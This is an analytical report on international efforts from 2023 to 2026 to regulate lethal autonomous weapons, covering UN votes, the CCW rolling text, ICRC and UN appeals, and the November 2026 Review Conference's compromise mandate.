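| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | States against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
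| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the expert group's elements |

In early 2024 the ICRC said that support for the first resolution "mirrored" the joint appeal. This was a generous reading, because the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) stressed the urgent need to address the problem but did not ask for a treaty. The next year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), noted Guterres's calls for one and asked the expert group to finish "preferably by the end of 2025". That would have left 2026 free for negotiations, but the group did not finish early. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to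 future negotiations", the closest states had come to the appeal.

The votes show wide support for action, but not from all important military powers. China abstained in 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but opposed the third. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes this shift partly to the change of administration.

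The expert group made progress on a draft. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegates went through it line by line. In New York Spoljaric called the text "a sound basis for negotiations". By 2025 most states accepted its phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which means the control a weapon needs depends on where and how people use it. Bruun and colleagues record that states still disagreed about the phrase's legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing humanitarian law implicitly requires such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance for obeying the law.

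States also disagreed about the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", but most delegations feared that this would exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. The ICRC suggested clarifying that such weapons were not excluded, and won initial support, including from Israel and the United States. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify a target as well as select and attack it, in order to exclude guided missiles. Others thought this too narrow.

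In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that those states were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. They did not specify that the result should be legally binding. Other governments still thought existing law was sufficient and wanted only further technical discussion.

### Whether AI would spare civilians

In all three resolutions, the Assembly recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". Some governments made stronger claims in the views they sent to Guterres for a 2025 report on military AI, listing greater precision and fewer errors than humans make among its benefits. If autonomous weapons did have these advantages, prohibiting their use against people could lead to more civilian deaths, because armies would fight with less accurate weapons instead.

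Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, answered this argument at the Security Council in September 2025. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight and regulation*, she said promoters of new weapons had made such claims for as long as the ICRC could remember. In the First World War they had advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they had advertised blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She said the ICRC had seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts.

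The history is a good reason to distrust sales claims, but it is only loosely comparable to the case of AI, because promoters of gas and lasers promised milder injuries, whereas supporters of AI promise better aim. Droege also gave no figures comparing civilian deaths with and without AI, and the destruction in current wars depends heavily on what commanders decide to attack and which explosives they use.

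The ICRC makes a stronger reply in its October 2025 legal paper, which argues that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime because enemies hack them, feed false signals to their sensors and try to deceive them. Good results on a test range may therefore not hold in combat. Precision also does not help if the weapon has chosen the wrong target, like the buses in Maurer's example.

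Better data on casualties would not end the disagreement. Spoljaric and Guterres called the targeting of people by machines a moral line, and a weapon that killed fewer civilians would still cross it. A government that judges weapons by casualties would have no reason to accept a prohibition on such a weapon.

The ICRC is more open to the argument about precision when AI only advises a commander. In its October working paper, the ICRC accepted that such tools "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm" if armies design and use them properly. But it warned that users struggle to understand why the software produces a given output, and that good data is scarce in war zones. Droege told the Security Council that the speed of these systems could lead to "simple rubber-stamping".

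Spoljaric had raised the same problem in Singapore, where she said that AI was accelerating decisions about whom and what to target beyond human cognitive capacity, and so making those decisions worse (Spoljaric, *We must adopt a human-centered approach*, 2024). She asked that human judgement "remain central", but did not ask for the treaty on autonomous weapons to cover these tools. States discussed military AI separately, at an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

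## The renewed appeal and the Geneva conference, 2026

In a June 2026 advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC asked states to strengthen the rolling text further, pass a UN General Assembly resolution on the urgency of beginning negotiations, and use the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol. It did not repeat Spoljaric and Guterres's 2023 call for states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026.

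Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, had already said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. But support for negotiations was growing. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text when the expert group's March session opened. A week later it counted over 70, after a group of African states and others had joined.

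Most of the arguments in the June paper were familiar, but some addressed the arms industry. The ICRC wrote that new rules would give developers clarity, save them costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. It also wrote that autonomous weapons were "already a reality", and that adding AI to them "exponentially increases unpredictability". It gave no measurements for the second claim, and the effect surely depends on the task. A classifier that recognises one type of radar adds much less uncertainty than one that searches a town for vehicles.

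### The joint appeal of 25 August

Spoljaric and Guterres renewed their appeal on 25 August in a statement that the ICRC published. In 2023 they had called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that people must not cross. This time they wrote that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which implies that nobody had crossed it yet. They cited no incident as evidence of how close people were to crossing it.

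They also wrote that the gap between "technological capability and regulatory constraint" had widened since 2023. This is hard to dispute, because the technology had improved while states had adopted no new rules. They were less precise about the harm. They said that "advanced technologies employed on the battlefield" were increasing the danger to civilians, but that phrase also covers remotely piloted drones and software that advises commanders, which the treaty they wanted would not regulate.

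In 2023 they had cited the alarm of scientists and industry leaders. This time they referred to the scientists and engineers "developing these systems" and called them the architects of the technology, but did not name any. Developers know how their software fails, so their warnings are good evidence of danger but weaker evidence for a particular treaty. An engineer who wants limits might prefer strict testing standards to a prohibition on targeting people.

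The first appeal did not mention accountability. In the renewed appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world where responsibility for errors and violations "becomes harder to establish". Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, was firmer in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. The two statements are compatible because the law still assigns responsibility to the commander, but an investigator would have to establish what the commander could have foreseen about a strike when the software had chosen its target, time and place.

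Their request had become more modest. In 2023 they asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026, but now they wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and gave no year for concluding them. They recalled their earlier appeal without mentioning its deadline, and said only that "this year must mark a turning point". Some news reports later confused the two requests. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, although the 2023 deadline was for concluding them.

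The first appeal had not said where governments should negotiate, but the second called the Review Conference "the clearest path available". This gave governments a decision to make in a particular week, which made it easier to see who was in favour. It also meant that a single government could block the request, and Russia had opposed a treaty for years.

### Whether autonomous weapons had already targeted people

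News reports differed on whether autonomous weapons were already in use. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, wrote that Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's arms unit, had told reporters that they "are already used in the battlefield" and in broader environments. But Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use. Blackburn wrote in Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'* that there had been no confirmed use of "fully autonomous weapons". Larson wrote more narrowly that experts knew of no confirmed case in which anyone had used such weapons to target humans directly.

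Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Gisel's statement is true under the ICRC's definition, which includes warships' anti-missile guns, but reporters who write about "killer robots" usually mean something closer to a machine that hunts people. Larson's wording is the most careful of the four and fits what the ICRC found in October 2025. In November, activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widespread.

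NPR cited a UN figure that drones had caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. It described the drones in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them remotely. The figure therefore shows how deadly drones already are with an operator, and it supports the case for a treaty only indirectly, by suggesting what the same forces might do with drones that have no operator.

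### A draft without the prohibition on targeting people

Guterres and Spoljaric called the past three years' work in Geneva the "ideal basis" for negotiations. Yet the expert group's draft did not prohibit the autonomous targeting of people, the red line in their own appeal. The ICRC objected to this omission in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026).

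The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, which is close to the first of the ICRC's two prohibitions. It did not include the second. It also left out a clause from the December 2025 version that limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, one of the limits Maurer had suggested in 2021.

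The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps. Its prohibition would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", language that closely follows the 1997 convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC argued that police might otherwise start using such weapons, a danger Spoljaric had raised in New York.

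The ICRC wanted these additions so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. If it did, Russia could fairly question the need for a treaty. Even so, the ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It was gambling that states would add the missing prohibition once talks had begun, although any one of them could block it under the CCW's consensus rule.

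### Two timetables for a protocol

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an expert group would have met for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven states did not specify any prohibitions, but the expert group would have built on the elements the experts had agreed in September. Magnus Løvold's reports are the most detailed account of the negotiations, but he is not a neutral observer because he writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

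Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference committee on the issue, released a slower plan on 23 October. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, it provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. That was only five more days than the rival plan, so the main difference was the extra year. The ICRC preferred the faster schedule. NPR reported that before the conference the ICRC had called for states to draft binding rules within a year, with the support of Guterres and Pope Leo XIV.

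On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". This largely met the second of the ICRC's June requests, although an instrument need not be binding. Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Russia and the United States had already made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

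On 12 November, four days before the conference, Spoljaric urged states in a statement to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". The ICRC's June paper and August working paper had both ended with nearly the same thought. On 13 November, the ICRC (2026) published its views and recommendations for the conference.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November with an argument about who could speak. Russia disputed the rights of observers, which disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected the objection, which Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a fight over whether and when the European Union could speak. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards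 negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026)). The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. On 18 November the ICRC warned that states had to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". By Thursday evening, however, delegates had put all the operative parts of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another disputed sentence, the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

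Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last night:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
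| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions to bring in Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had given up any commitment to a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The head of its delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected this was a tactic.

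### What states adopted

The CCW's 128 member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be binding, whether it would be a protocol, or what it would prohibit. If the talks produce a text, a later CCW meeting must still adopt it as a protocol before it can bind anyone, and any member can block that step too.

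The choice of verb mattered less than it seemed to at the time. States had also agreed to "elaborate" in 2021, but then it was only "possible measures". In 2023 they asked the expert group for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have agreed to work on the instrument itself, which is some progress. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because those words would have given the instrument at least an outline of the ICRC's proposal.

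Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, described the task as if that outline were still in place. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which states can regulate. But the first group depends on existing law, so a government that thinks existing law allows autonomous weapons to target soldiers could accept his description and still reject the ICRC's second prohibition.

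Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is nearly right, since each can still veto binding rules in the CCW. But the United States had proposed five years and explicitly non-binding guidelines, while the decision allows two years and leaves a binding result possible.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less positively. The ICRC (2026) was less positive. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument and renewed its call for one.

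### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Many campaigners blamed the forum as well as the governments. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said the consensus principle had produced "an empty agreement". Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would now have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The critics can also point out that a large majority could not get the word "negotiate" into the agreement. About 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

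Some governments had expressed doubts beforehand. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. In den Bosch had said in March that there was a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the conference did not agree to negotiate.

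It is a risk because Russia and the United States would probably stay out. Negotiators who defended the compromise told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. A better argument for this side is that several European countries have withdrawn from the landmine convention over threats from Russia. A government that expects to fight an opponent outside a treaty may decide that it is too dangerous to stay in the treaty. A prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure.

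But the CCW does not solve that problem, because Russia could spend years weakening a protocol there and then decline to join it. Staying in the CCW makes sense if the major powers might accept some limits they helped write. The events of the last night give little reason to expect this, at least from Russia, which would not agree to negotiate even when the result could have been non-binding.

The alternative would be a treaty that willing states negotiate by themselves, as they did on mines, or through the General Assembly. The October vote suggests that supporters could find a majority there. However, the 163 states voted to ask the CCW to negotiate, and some may have done so because this kept the matter in a forum where the major powers take part. Supporters of a treaty have to decide whether to start elsewhere now or wait until the CCW's two years are over.

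Spoljaric addressed the Security Council on 24 November, three days after the conference ended, in a debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. She said that no means or method of fighting should take warfare "beyond the limits of human control". This principle is broader than the treaty she had been asking for, since it could also apply to software that only advises commanders. Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, told the same meeting that killer robots "must have no place in our future".

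Neither that principle nor the ICRC's call after the conference commits her to another forum. She had allowed for one in May 2025, when she asked states to consider the UN, the CCW "and other settings". The August appeal also described the Review Conference as the clearest path, not the only one.
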